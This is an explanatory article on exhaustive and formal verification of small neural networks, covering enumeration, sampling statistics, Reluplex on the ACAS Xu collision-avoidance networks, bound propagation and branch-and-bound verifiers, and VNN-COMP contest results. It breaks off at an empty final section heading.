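# Exhaustive verification of small neural networks over finite input domains

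## What it means to check a neural network on every input

Exhaustive verification of a neural network means determining how it behaves on every input in a stated set. Ordinary testing checks only some of those inputs, so behavior on the rest must be inferred. Researchers have exhaustively checked the ACAS Xu networks, which produce collision-avoidance advisories for unmanned aircraft, and very small transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) that do toy arithmetic. Most of these networks are tiny by current standards, largely because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with input length.

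In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) traces both halves of the subject, learning machines and proofs about programs, to Alan Turing. Turing described a simple learning machine in 1948 and a year later proved by hand that a short program always computes the factorial of its input. He split the program into single instructions, proved a small result about each one and combined the results, a method still used in proofs about neural networks.

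### Networks and specifications

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns a list of numbers. Albarghouthi's smallest example has one input, x. One node computes 2x + 1 and the next replaces any negative value with zero, so the whole network is f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1). The replacement step is called a ReLU (rectified linear unit). Larger networks stack many such steps in layers. Each node multiplies the values it receives by constants (the weights), adds another constant, and applies a ReLU or a similar function. Training sets the constants, which do not change afterward, so the trained network is an ordinary mathematical function. A classifier has one output for each possible answer, and its answer is the one with the largest output.

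A specification is a precise statement of what the output must satisfy. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, write it in a form that fits most of the field:

for all x: P(x) ⇒ R(f(x))

P defines which inputs the specification covers, and R is the condition on the output. For the small network above, P(x) could be "x is a whole number from −10 to 10" and R could be "the output is at most 20". One ACAS Xu specification has the same form. If an intruding aircraft is nearby and approaching from the left, the network must advise a strong right turn.

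Much of what people want from a network does not fit this form. Nobody can define mathematically what it takes to recognize a cat in a photograph, so Albarghouthi regards a full proof of correctness for such tasks as unrealistic. One can still state partial properties, such as a safety rule like the one for aircraft, or local robustness, which means that no small change to one given input changes the network's answer. Finding the largest of four numbers is convenient for this kind of work because, unlike most learned tasks, it has a complete definition of the right answer.

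Any mistake in the specification also carries over into the proof. In *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, Hillel Wayne argues that we can prove only that something conforms to a specification, not that it is correct. His own worked example contained a faulty specification, which he noticed only while checking the essay for errors.

### Counterexamples and passed tests

The specification "at most 20" is false for the small network because f(10) = 21, even though the other 20 inputs all pass. Testing ten of the 21 inputs at random would miss this counterexample slightly more than half the time.

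Counterexamples are also useful because anyone can check one by running the network once. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes how the field's annual contest relies on this. The organizers generally do not know the right verdict on a problem in advance, so when two tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation must supply an input that proves it. The organizers run the network on that input and accept the violation only if the output breaks the specification. A tool loses 150 points for an incorrect verdict and gains 10 for a correct one.

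A function with finitely many inputs can be proved correct by testing it on all of them, as Wayne points out. Dijkstra concluded in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that a program has none, which is too strong if taken literally. But passing tests on only some inputs doesn't settle whether the function is correct on the rest.

Take a domain of 16,777,216 inputs, the number of ways to write down four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Suppose that an engineer draws a million of them at random and the network passes every time. If the true share of failing inputs is π, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent draws is (1 − π)ⁿ. The standard upper limit on π is the value at which this chance has fallen to 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench to the bedside*, a paper on small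 medical trials in which no patient suffers the feared side effect, gives the solution:

π ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a million random inputs produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 in a million, with 95% confidence. At that rate, the network could still fail on about 50 of the 16,777,216 possible inputs. If only one input failed, a million random draws would miss it about 94% of the time. Lowering the upper limit to a single failing input would take roughly 50 million random draws, about three times as many checks as testing every input once.

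The calculation also assumes that failures matter in proportion to how likely a random draw is to hit them. This does not hold when an adversary searches for bad inputs or when a control system repeatedly encounters the same difficult situation.

With conventional software, testers can sometimes divide the inputs into classes that the program treats alike and try one from each. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries, explains why this is hard for neural networks. Most inputs run through the same code, so the program's branches don't separate them into useful classes, and nobody knows how to divide the possible images into equivalent classes another way. The paper calls exhaustive testing of learned components "usually impossible".

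### Limited domains and how to count them

Limiting the domain makes it possible to check every input, so the result no longer has to be qualified with "usually". Software engineers call this bounded exhaustive testing. In *Software Assurance by Bounded Exhaustive Testing*, Coppit, Yang and colleagues (2005) applied it to Galileo, a tool that NASA used to estimate the reliability of complex equipment. Galileo's inputs are diagrams of how component failures combine. The team generated every valid diagram up to a size limit, ran more than 250,000 of them, and found faults in the tool, in the formal specification and in the program that supplied the reference answers.

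The result of such a check covers only the chosen domain, so a proof about whole numbers from −10 to 10 does not establish anything about 11. Software testers often hope for more because of what Daniel Jackson (2019), in *Alloy*, calls the small scope hypothesis. It holds that most bugs show up in some small example, so a search of all small examples will probably find them. The hypothesis is an observation about designs that people write, not a theorem, and there is little reason to expect the same regularity in a trained network.

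Whether a domain is small enough to list depends on how many positions an input has and how many values each can take. If each of k positions can hold any of v tokens (the symbols a network reads), there are vᵏ inputs. With 64 tokens and four positions, that is 64⁴, the 16,777,216 above. A fifth position multiplies the number by 64. For numerical inputs, the total is the product of the number of levels each input can take. Jia and Rinard round the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network to 32, 41, 41, 4 and 4 levels, which makes 860,672 combinations. Without rounding, five 32-bit numbers would allow up to 2¹⁶⁰ inputs, though some bit patterns do not encode ordinary numbers and a specification may exclude others.

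The times below assume a million network runs a second.

| Domain | Number of inputs | Time to run them all |
|---|---|---|
| Five inputs rounded to 32, 41, 41, 4 and 4 levels | 860,672 | under 1 second |
| Four positions, 64 tokens | 16,777,216 | 17 seconds |
| Five positions, 64 tokens | about 1.07 billion | 18 minutes |
| Eight positions, 64 tokens | about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 9 years |
| Ten positions, 64 tokens | about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37,000 years |
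| Five 32-bit numbers | up to about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ | about 5 × 10³⁴ years |

All of these domains are finite, but the last two are too large to check exhaustively in practice. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs that are ten tokens long.

Dijkstra made the same calculation for a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, and at tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. He concluded that establishing the correctness of such a mechanism requires using its internal structure rather than treating it as a black box. Modern hardware doing a billion multiplications a second could try them all in about 208 days, but two 64-bit integers have 2¹²⁸ possible multiplications, which is still far too many to try.

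### Enumeration, solver search and compact proof

Enumeration, or brute force, is the black-box method. It runs the network on every input in the domain and compares each output with the specification. For the small network f, this takes 21 runs. Enumeration requires no theory of how the network works and applies to any architecture one can run, so the main obstacle is the size of the domain.

A solver uses the network's structure to work out what must be true of any violation. In the small example, a violation is an x in the domain for which max(0, 2x + 1) > 20. The solver considers two cases. If the ReLU is off, the output is 0 and cannot exceed 20. If it is on, then 2x + 1 > 20, so x > 9.5. The only such number in the domain is 10, which the solver returns as a counterexample. If the domain were the whole numbers from −10 to 9, neither case would allow a violation, so the specification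 would hold. The same two cases would be enough for the whole numbers from minus one billion to 9. Such a solver can even treat x as any real number in a range, whose values could not all be listed.

A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, so a solver is useful only if it can rule out most of them without checking each one. Jackson reports that solvers can often do this for software designs. A small design in his Alloy language can have about 10³⁷ states, too many to list in many times the age of the universe, yet a solver can usually settle a question about the design after examining a tiny portion of them. Neural networks are a different kind of problem, and how well solvers work on them has to be tested.

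The remaining route, compact proof, starts from an explanation of how the particular network works. For f, the largest input gives the largest output, because 2x + 1 rises with x and a ReLU never reverses the order of two values. The single run f(9) = 19 therefore shows that no input in the domain, which ends at 9, gives an output above 19. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) developed this idea for small transformers. Each of its proofs includes a computation that takes the network's weights and returns a number. A mathematical argument then shows that this number can never exceed the network's true average score, whatever the weights are. The argument only has to be written once, so the work of checking a proof is essentially the work of running the computation, measured in FLOPs (single floating-point arithmetic operations).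 A proof counts as compact if checking it takes less computation than enumeration.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and returns a verdict. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) uses a slightly stricter definition of soundness that also requires counterexamples to be genuine. The difference matters little in practice, since a false counterexample can be detected by running the network on it.

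Many useful verifiers are sound but incomplete. For example, a network might feed x, between 0 and 1, into two identical ReLUs and subtract one result from the other, so the output is always 0. A verifier that tracks only the range of each value computes that both ReLUs lie between 0 and 1, and therefore that their difference lies between −1 and 1. This range is correct but too wide to prove that the output stays below 0.6, so the verifier has to return "unknown". That result is not evidence of a violation. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) notes that any proof an incomplete method does find is valid. Splitting the input range in half solves the problem in this example, because the same calculation then shows that the two ReLUs differ by at most 0.5 within each half, which proves the property. Many complete verifiers repeat this step, computing bounds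 that take little compute and splitting wherever the bounds are too loose.

A program that implements a sound verification algorithm can still have bugs. Contest organizers look for them mostly by comparing the verdicts of different tools, which fails if every tool makes the same mistake. *SoundnessBench* (2024) uses networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples, so a verifier that reports a proof on one of them is certainly wrong. A computer also rounds at every step when it runs a network, so the network it runs differs from the mathematical one. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that a proof about the mathematical network need not hold for the one the computer runs. Enumeration avoids this problem if one runs every input through the same implementation that will be in use.

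### Every input, or a share of them

"Every input satisfies the property" is one kind of guarantee. "The network answers at least a share b of the inputs correctly" is another, and the two are easy to confuse because both rest on a proof about the whole domain. Gross and colleagues prove the latter kind. Their general form is

E[score] ≥ b

where the average runs over a stated distribution of inputs. In their experiments each input counts equally and the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so b is an accuracy lower bound: a proved minimum for the share of the domain that the network gets right.

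A lower bound b on accuracy is vacuous if it is true but too weak to be informative. For example, b = 0 is always valid and takes no work to prove, because no network has an accuracy below 0%. Enumeration gives the exact accuracy but requires running the network on every input. Compact proofs fall between these extremes, and their quality depends on both how much computation they take and how close b comes to the true accuracy.

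A proved accuracy bound of b = 0.95 on a domain of 16,777,216 inputs still allows as many as 838,860 wrong answers, and the proof need not identify them. The million random tests are more useful to someone who only wants a good estimate of average accuracy, because they support a figure above 99.999%, though with 95% confidence rather than the certainty of a proof. Accuracy on a domain of N equally weighted inputs changes in steps of 1/N, so a proved bound shows that every answer is correct only if it is above 1 − 1/N. For N = 16,777,216, that threshold is about 0.99999994.

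## Proving properties of the ACAS Xu networks with Reluplex

A collision-avoidance system needs a guarantee that holds for every input, because a high average score doesn't rule out a collision in a particular encounter. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved such guarantees for a prototype of ACAS Xu. Their proofs cover real-valued inputs, so they built a solver instead of using enumeration.

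### From a lookup table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu chooses among five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means the aircraft can keep its course. The other four are weak turns (1.5 degrees per second) and strong turns (3 degrees per second) to the left or right. The choice depends on seven quantities: the distance to the intruding aircraft, the direction in which it lies, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

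The designers calculated in advance how good each advisory is in each situation and stored the scores in a table. According to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018), the full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. A thinned version, with 120 million grid points and five scores at each, still took up more than 2 GB. Certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, so the designers wanted something that would run on old hardware, where anything under about 120 MB would be small enough.

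A neural network trained to reproduce the scores needed only 2.4 MB, but computing an advisory took 50 times as long as looking one up. Julian and colleagues solved this by training 45 separate small networks, one for each combination of nine values for the time until loss of vertical separation and five for the previous advisory. Only one of these networks has to run in any given situation.

In the version that Katz and colleagues verified, each network takes the five remaining quantities as inputs and has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Its five outputs are scores for the five advisories, and the lowest score is the best. All 45 networks together need less than 3 MB. The developers divided the problem because of hardware limits, but Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018) point out in *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* that this division also made verification easier,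 since each proof covers only one small network.

### Why 1.5 million simulated encounters were not enough

Julian and colleagues tested the single large network in 1.5 million simulated encounters with varied flight paths and sensor noise. The probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.27 in 10,000 with the network and 1.55 in 10,000 with the table. They also enumerated the grid, running the network at all 120 million points. The network's advisory differed from the table's at about 2% of them.

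Enumerating the grid would describe the table completely, because the system uses the nearest entry for any input between grid points. A network computes a new output for every input, so even if it matched the table at all 120 million points, it could still give a bad advisory between them.

Katz and colleagues describe the 1.5 million simulated encounters as exhaustive testing, but acknowledge that these, too, are not enough to rule out faulty behavior in a continuous network.

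### How Reluplex searches for a violation

Like the solver in the earlier one-ReLU example, Reluplex looks for a violation. It takes the constraints that define a region of inputs, adds the condition that the output breaks the specification, and searches for values that satisfy all the constraints.

The constraints and everything in the network except the ReLUs are linear, so the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, can handle them. It gives each variable a trial value and a permitted range, then moves variables into their ranges one at a time while adjusting others to keep the equations true. If a variable is out of range and no other variable has room to bring it back, the problem has no solution.

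A ReLU doesn't fit into this method because max(0, x) is not linear. The naive workaround is to solve a separate linear problem for every combination of ReLUs being on or off. A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues report that, in practice, solvers using this approach come close to trying all the combinations, and that earlier dedicated tools had handled only networks with 10 to 20 hidden nodes.

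Reluplex (the name combines "ReLU" and "simplex") puts off the decision. It represents each ReLU by a pair of variables, b for the value that goes in and f for the value that comes out. The simplex method may at first treat b and f as almost unrelated, requiring only that f is not negative. The search then runs as follows:

1. Use simplex steps to bring every variable into its permitted range.
2. Look for a pair in which f is not equal to max(0, b). If there is none, the current values are a solution.
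3. Repair one such pair by changing b to match f, or f to match b. This may push other variables out of range, so return to step 1.
4. If the same pair has needed five repairs, split the problem into one case where the ReLU is on and another where it is off.

The limit of five came from experiment. A lower limit would cause more splits, and a higher one would make the solver spend more time on repairs that may never succeed.

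Katz and colleagues illustrate the search with a network that has one input x and two ReLUs. The first ReLU receives b₁ = x, the second receives b₂ = −x, and the network's output is the sum of the ReLUs' outputs, y = f₁ + f₂. They ask whether any input between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. Such inputs exist, because the output equals the input in this range, but Reluplex has to find one. It starts with every value at zero.

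| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y ≠ f₁ + f₂ |
| Raise f₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ ≠ max(0, b₁) |
| Raise b₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₁ ≠ x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₂ ≠ −x |
| Lower b₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

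The search ends with x = 0.5 and never has to split on either ReLU. (Strictly speaking, the equations never fail along the way. Reluplex gives each equation an extra variable that absorbs the error, and the permitted range of that variable is exactly zero.)

### Tighter bounds and case splits

Repairs can find a solution but cannot show that none exists, so Reluplex uses bounds for that. Suppose we ask whether the same network can output 1.5 or more when x is between 0 and 1. Then b₁ is also between 0 and 1, so f₁ is at most 1. Since b₂ is between −1 and 0, f₂ must be 0. The output is therefore at most 1, and the answer is no.

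Reluplex derives bounds like these throughout the search. They often make splitting on a ReLU unnecessary, because the ReLU is on if its b must be positive and off if its b must be negative.

If x can be anywhere between −1 and 1, bounds alone no longer settle the question, because they allow f₁ and f₂ to both be 1, which would give an output of 2. Repairs keep failing, so Reluplex splits on the first ReLU. If it is on, x is at least 0, so f₂ is 0 and y is at most 1. If it is off, f₁ is 0, and again y is at most 1. This single split settles both ReLUs and proves that y cannot reach 1.5, whereas the naive method would have solved four linear problems.

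The same thing happened on a larger scale in the ACAS Xu networks, where Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds determined all the others. Reluplex can also undo several splits together. If it has made eight nested splits and finds a contradiction that the fifth one caused, it discards the sixth, seventh and eighth without exploring their remaining cases.

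In exact arithmetic, Reluplex is sound and complete. It is complete because it can always fall back on splitting every ReLU, which must eventually terminate but may take too long to be practical.

### Why the worst case is hard

Katz and colleagues also argued that no algorithm is likely to avoid the exponential worst case, because deciding whether some input to a ReLU network satisfies given linear constraints on the input and output is NP-complete. There are many NP-complete problems, and a proposed solution to any of them is easy to check, but nobody knows an algorithm that is always fast for even one. A fast algorithm for one would give fast algorithms for all of them.

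The argument turns a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to make all of them true at once by choosing which variables are true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a network can compute "not q" as 1 − q, and a single ReLU is enough for a clause:

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

A clause's value is 1 if at least one of its three terms is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network adds up these values for all n clauses. It can output n only if some assignment of the variables makes every clause true, so a verifier that always ran quickly would also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

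In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) found and repaired gaps in the published proof. The construction has to exclude real inputs such as 0.5, which are neither true nor false. Katz and colleagues tried to do this by requiring max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε for a very small ε, but x = 0.5 gives 0, which meets that requirement. Sälzer and Lange instead used two ReLUs to compute |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1.

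Sälzer and Lange also repaired the argument that a proposed solution is easy to check. The original proof used the violating input as the solution, without showing that such an input can always be written in a reasonable number of digits. They instead used the on-off pattern of the ReLUs. Once that pattern is known, only a linear problem remains, which is solvable in polynomial time.

This second repair also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. If that number has a fixed limit, so does the number of patterns, and the problem can be solved in polynomial time however many inputs the network has. For enumeration, the obstacle is the number of inputs. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem remains hard even for networks with one layer and one output.

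These results concern the worst case. They don't imply that any particular network is hard to verify, so whether Reluplex could verify the ACAS Xu networks had to be tested.

### Results in 2017

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about two of the networks. Each question was whether a given output could reach a given value, and each solver had four hours per question.

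| Solver | Questions solved out of 8 | Time per solved question |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 | |
| Z3 | 0 | |
| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSat | 2 | 2,040 and 9,780 seconds |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1 second each |
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |

Gurobi's logs support the idea that case splitting was the bottleneck, since it finished almost immediately when it could avoid splits and ran out of time whenever it needed them. However, all eight questions had an input that satisfied the constraints, so the comparison measured how quickly each tool could find one. Proving that no such input exists is usually harder.

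The main experiment did require such proofs. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties and checked each on the networks to which it applied. The table below gives the total time and number of splits for the networks in each row.

| Property | Networks and outcome | Time (seconds) | Case splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the clear-of-conflict score is at most 1,500 | 41 proved | 394,517 | 1,522,384 |
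| | 4 timed out | | |
| 2. Same situation: clear of conflict never has the worst score | 1 proved | 463 | 88,388 |
| | 35 violated | 82,419 | 284,515 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never clear of conflict | 42 proved | 28,156 | 52,080 |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower: never clear of conflict | 42 proved | 12,475 | 23,940 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 proved | 19,355 | 58,914 |
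| 6. Intruder far away: clear of conflict | 1 proved | 180,288 | 548,496 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 timed out | | |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": clear of conflict or weak left | 1 violated | 40,102 | 116,697 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": strong left | 1 proved | 99,634 | 227,002 |
| 10. Intruder far away after "strong left": clear of conflict | 1 proved | 19,944 | 88,520 |

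Reluplex was run on 171 pairs of a property and a network. It proved the property in 130 cases, found counterexamples in 36 and left five unsettled. The settled cases took about ten days of computing in total. Property 1 took four and a half of those days, an average of 2.7 hours for each of the 41 networks on which Reluplex proved it. Reluplex was a proof-of-concept program from 2017, and later verifiers are much faster.

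Reluplex needed far fewer splits than the worst case. Proving property 1 took about 37,000 splits per network, compared with 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. The maximum nesting depth, averaged over the networks for each result, ranged from 21 to 69 splits, so most of the 300 ReLUs never needed to be split.

Property 7 probably timed out because its region is so large, covering every distance up to 60,760 feet, every direction and heading, and the full range of speeds. Separate experiments on local robustness show how steeply solving time can rise with the size of the region. For one input, Katz and colleagues proved in 6 seconds that changing each value by up to 0.01 would not alter the advisory. Allowing changes of up to 0.1 raised the time to 14,560 seconds, or about four hours. They also tried to prove robustness around all inputs at once, but this requires two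 copies of the network in the same problem, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and it worked only on small networks.

### When a violated property is acceptable

Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" is never the worst of the five options when the intruder is at least 55,948 feet (about 17 km) away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the aircraft itself flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. This requirement seems reasonable for such a distant, slow intruder. The property failed on 35 of the 36 networks that Katz and colleagues checked, but they judged this behavior acceptable.

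Their explanation is that the networks strongly favor repeating the previous advisory. All 36 networks are used when the previous advisory was a turn, so they may advise another turn even when the intruder is far away.

This explains why a turn might get the best score, but not fully why "clear of conflict" would get the worst one, below even a turn in the opposite direction. A penalty in the lookup table may explain the rest. Julian and colleagues write that it applies to "clear of conflict", even at long range, if the previous advisory was a turn and the two aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other by flying straight on. The designers added it to keep the system from ending an alert too early. If the networks learned this penalty from the table, the designers may have intended "clear of conflict" to score very badly here.

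The property sounded like common sense but was wrong for a system whose advice depends on its previous advice. Reluplex could show only that the networks violated the property, so people who knew the design had to decide which was at fault. This is a legitimate use of a verifier, but people who can excuse violations after seeing them may also excuse a real fault. It would be safer to write the exception into the property and run the solver again.

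Katz and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about property 8. The counterexample showed a network giving a different advisory from the table. This discrepancy had already appeared in simulations, and they treated it as a fault to fix by retraining. The table was in effect a second specification, which the ten formulas only partly captured.

### What the proofs cover

A short description of a property can make a proof sound broader than it is. Property 5 is about an intruder that is "near and approaching from the left". In the formal version, the intruder is 250 to 400 feet away and 11 to 23 degrees to the left. Its heading is within 0.3 degrees of directly opposite the other aircraft's, and neither aircraft flies faster than 400 feet per second. By volume, this region is about six billionths of the region in property 7. The proof also applies to only one of the 45 networks.

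Volume is a poor measure of a property's importance, since dangerous encounters take up a small part of the input space. But the input limits do matter for property 6. Its informal description requires "clear of conflict" whenever the intruder is sufficiently far away, while the formal version covers only the same narrow range of headings, less than a thousandth of all possible ones. The proof therefore does not apply to a distant intruder crossing the aircraft's path at a right angle.

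Each proof covers every combination of real input values in its region, including those between grid points, so it guarantees more than the simulations or tests at the 120 million grid points could. The guarantee applies to the network in exact real arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that even this is not fully assured, because their solver is subject to rounding error.

The networks were also an early prototype. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) still described the ACAS Xu decision logic as a set of large lookup tables and neural networks as one proposed way to compress them. None of the ten properties covers whether an aircraft following the advisories will avoid a collision, which depends on how both aircraft move between advisories.

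## Faster complete verifiers and the size of network they can handle

Reluplex took about ten days of computing on the ACAS Xu properties and did not settle five cases. At VNN-COMP 2025, the field's annual contest, three verifiers settled every case in under two minutes each. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools now use much the same method. These tools compute limits on the output for a whole region of inputs at once (bound propagation) and split the region when the limits are too loose (branch and bound).

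### Bounding a small network

Consider a network with one input x, which can be any real number from −1 to 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

The property to prove is y ≤ 0.6. It holds because the output is 0 for negative x, rises with x until both reach 0.5, and then stays at 0.5. A verifier has to prove this without a graph, since the graph of a real network would have too many dimensions to draw.

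Interval bounds take the least computation. The first ReLU receives a value between −1 and 1, so its output f₁ is between 0 and 1. The second receives a value between −1.5 and 0.5, so its output f₂ is between 0 and 0.5. So y is at most 1 − 0 = 1, which is correct but doesn't prove the property. The calculation pairs f₁ = 1, which requires x = 1, with f₂ = 0, which requires x to be at most 0.5. This happens because the intervals are computed separately for each ReLU, even though both depend on the same x.

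Linear bounds do keep that record. If a ReLU's input b lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output f satisfies three inequalities:

f ≥ 0, f ≥ b, f ≤ u(b − l)/(u − l)

On a graph of f against b, these constraints enclose a triangle, hence the name "triangle relaxation". The true ReLU follows the two lower sides, and the third side joins its end points. A ReLU that is on or off throughout the region needs no approximation.

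For the first ReLU, l = −1 and u = 1, so f₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2. For the second, f₂ ≥ 0 and f₂ ≥ x − 0.5. Together these give

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − max(0, x − 0.5)

The right-hand side peaks at 0.75, when x = 0.5. This bound is better than 1 but still above 0.6. The point x = 0.5 is not a counterexample either, because the network's actual output there is 0.5. The triangle allows f₁ to be 0.75 at that point, although its true value is 0.5.

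Finding the best bound that all the triangles in a large network allow means solving a large linear problem, and a verifier may have to do this for thousands of regions. α,β-CROWN, a verifier from a team led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, usually takes a shortcut. It replaces the two lower sides of each triangle with a single line, f ≥ αb, which lies below the ReLU for any α between 0 and 1. In the example, this gives

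y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(x − 0.5)

The right-hand side is linear in x, so its maximum is at one end of the range. The bound is 1 with α = 0, 1.5 with α = 1, and 0.75 with α = 0.5, which is as good as the full triangle. Every choice of α gives a valid bound, so the program can search for a good α with the same kind of gradient method that trains networks, and stop at any time. In a deeper network, the program works backward from the output, replacing each ReLU with a line until the formula contains only the inputs.

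### Splitting until every piece is settled

No choice of lines can prove y ≤ 0.6 over the whole range, so the verifier splits on the first ReLU. If this ReLU is off, x is at most 0 and f₁ = 0, so y = −f₂ ≤ 0. If it is on, f₁ = x, and f₂ ≥ x − 0.5 gives y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. Both cases satisfy the property without a split on the second ReLU, and the true maximum of y is 0.5.

On a larger network, the verifier repeats the same steps:

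1. Compute a bound on the output for a region.
2. If the bound proves the property there, discard the region.
3. Otherwise, run the network on promising inputs from the region. If one breaks the property, stop and return it.
4. If none does, split the region in two and return to step 1 with each part.

Many tools search for counterexamples before computing any bounds, because finding one quickly makes the rest of the work unnecessary. For example, if the property had been y ≤ 0.4, running the network once at x = 0.5 would have refuted it.

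Like Reluplex, the procedure is complete but can take exponential time in the worst case. The regions are independent, so a graphics processor can bound many of them at once.

The β in the name refers to the part of the method that handles the conditions splits introduce. In the example, "the first ReLU is on" means that x is at least 0, so the verifier can shorten the range. Deeper in a network, the condition concerns a hidden value and may cut through the input region at an angle. The verifier then keeps the original range and adds the condition to the formula.

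Suppose that we want a lower limit on y when the first ReLU is on. The triangle for the second ReLU gives f₂ ≤ (x + 1)/4, so y ≥ 0.75x − 0.25. If x can be as low as −1, this limit is −1. But x is at least 0 in this case, so subtracting βx, for any β that is not negative, leaves a valid lower limit:

y ≥ (0.75 − β)x − 0.25

With β = 0.75, the limit rises to −0.25, even though x still ranges from −1 to 1 in the calculation. The verifier can adjust β the same way it adjusts α.

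Other tools use different techniques. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, and CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, use zonotopes, shapes that also record how several values depend on the same inputs. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, uses a technique from logic solvers. When it finds an impossible combination of on and off ReLUs, it records that combination and avoids it in the rest of the search.

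A verifier can split the inputs instead of the ReLUs. This works well for ACAS Xu, where halving all five input ranges makes only 32 smaller boxes. Doing the same to an image with 3,072 input values would make 2³⁰⁷² boxes. PyRAT therefore splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks.

### ACAS Xu in under two minutes per case

The VNN-COMP set of ACAS Xu problems is slightly larger than the 2017 set. It includes properties 1 to 4 for all 45 networks, as did the 2019 tests of Marabou, a later tool from Reluplex's developers. Properties 5 to 10 still apply to one network each, for a total of 186 cases. Each tool has 116 seconds per case.

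*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the same set a year later.

| Verifier | Cases settled in 2025 | Cases settled in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 186 | 186 |
| PyRAT | 185 | 186 |
| Vibecheck | did not enter | 186 |
| NeuralSAT | 186 | 183 |
| nnenum | 186 | 183, plus 1 wrong |
| CORA | 183 | 184 |
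| NNV | 110 | 177 |
| SobolBox | 161, plus 1 wrong | 157 |
| SuperSimple | did not enter | 92 |

The tools that settled all 186 cases proved the property in 139 and found counterexamples in the other 47. The 186 cases include property 7 and the four networks on which Reluplex could not settle property 1. Reluplex took about 50 hours to prove property 6, so a proof in under 116 seconds is more than 1,500 times as fast.

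Some of this improvement comes from newer hardware, since most contestants used a graphics processor. But in 2025 nnenum settled all 186 cases on a machine with 64 virtual processors and no graphics processor. Stanley Bak's group at Stony Brook University developed nnenum from methods that Bak, Hoang-Dung Tran and colleagues published in 2020. It tracks a geometric description of all the values that a region of inputs can produce, starting with rough approximations and refining them when necessary. In 2026 nnenum and NeuralSAT again proved all 139 true cases and missed only counterexamples, possibly because the organizers checked those more strictly that year.

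SuperSimple's results help show how much splitting contributes. Konstantin Kaulen wrote it as a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never splits. It proved 54 of the 139 true cases. The other 85 needed splitting or tighter bounds than it could compute.

Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University consider many of the established problems too easy or too hard to distinguish modern verifiers. Their program, Relusplitter, rewrites networks, including some of the ACAS Xu ones, so that they compute the same function but have more ReLUs that can be either on or off. This doesn't change whether the property holds, but it makes the property harder to prove. The difficulty therefore depends partly on how a network represents its function, and a network's size is only a rough guide to how long a proof will take.

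### Results of the 2025 and 2026 contests

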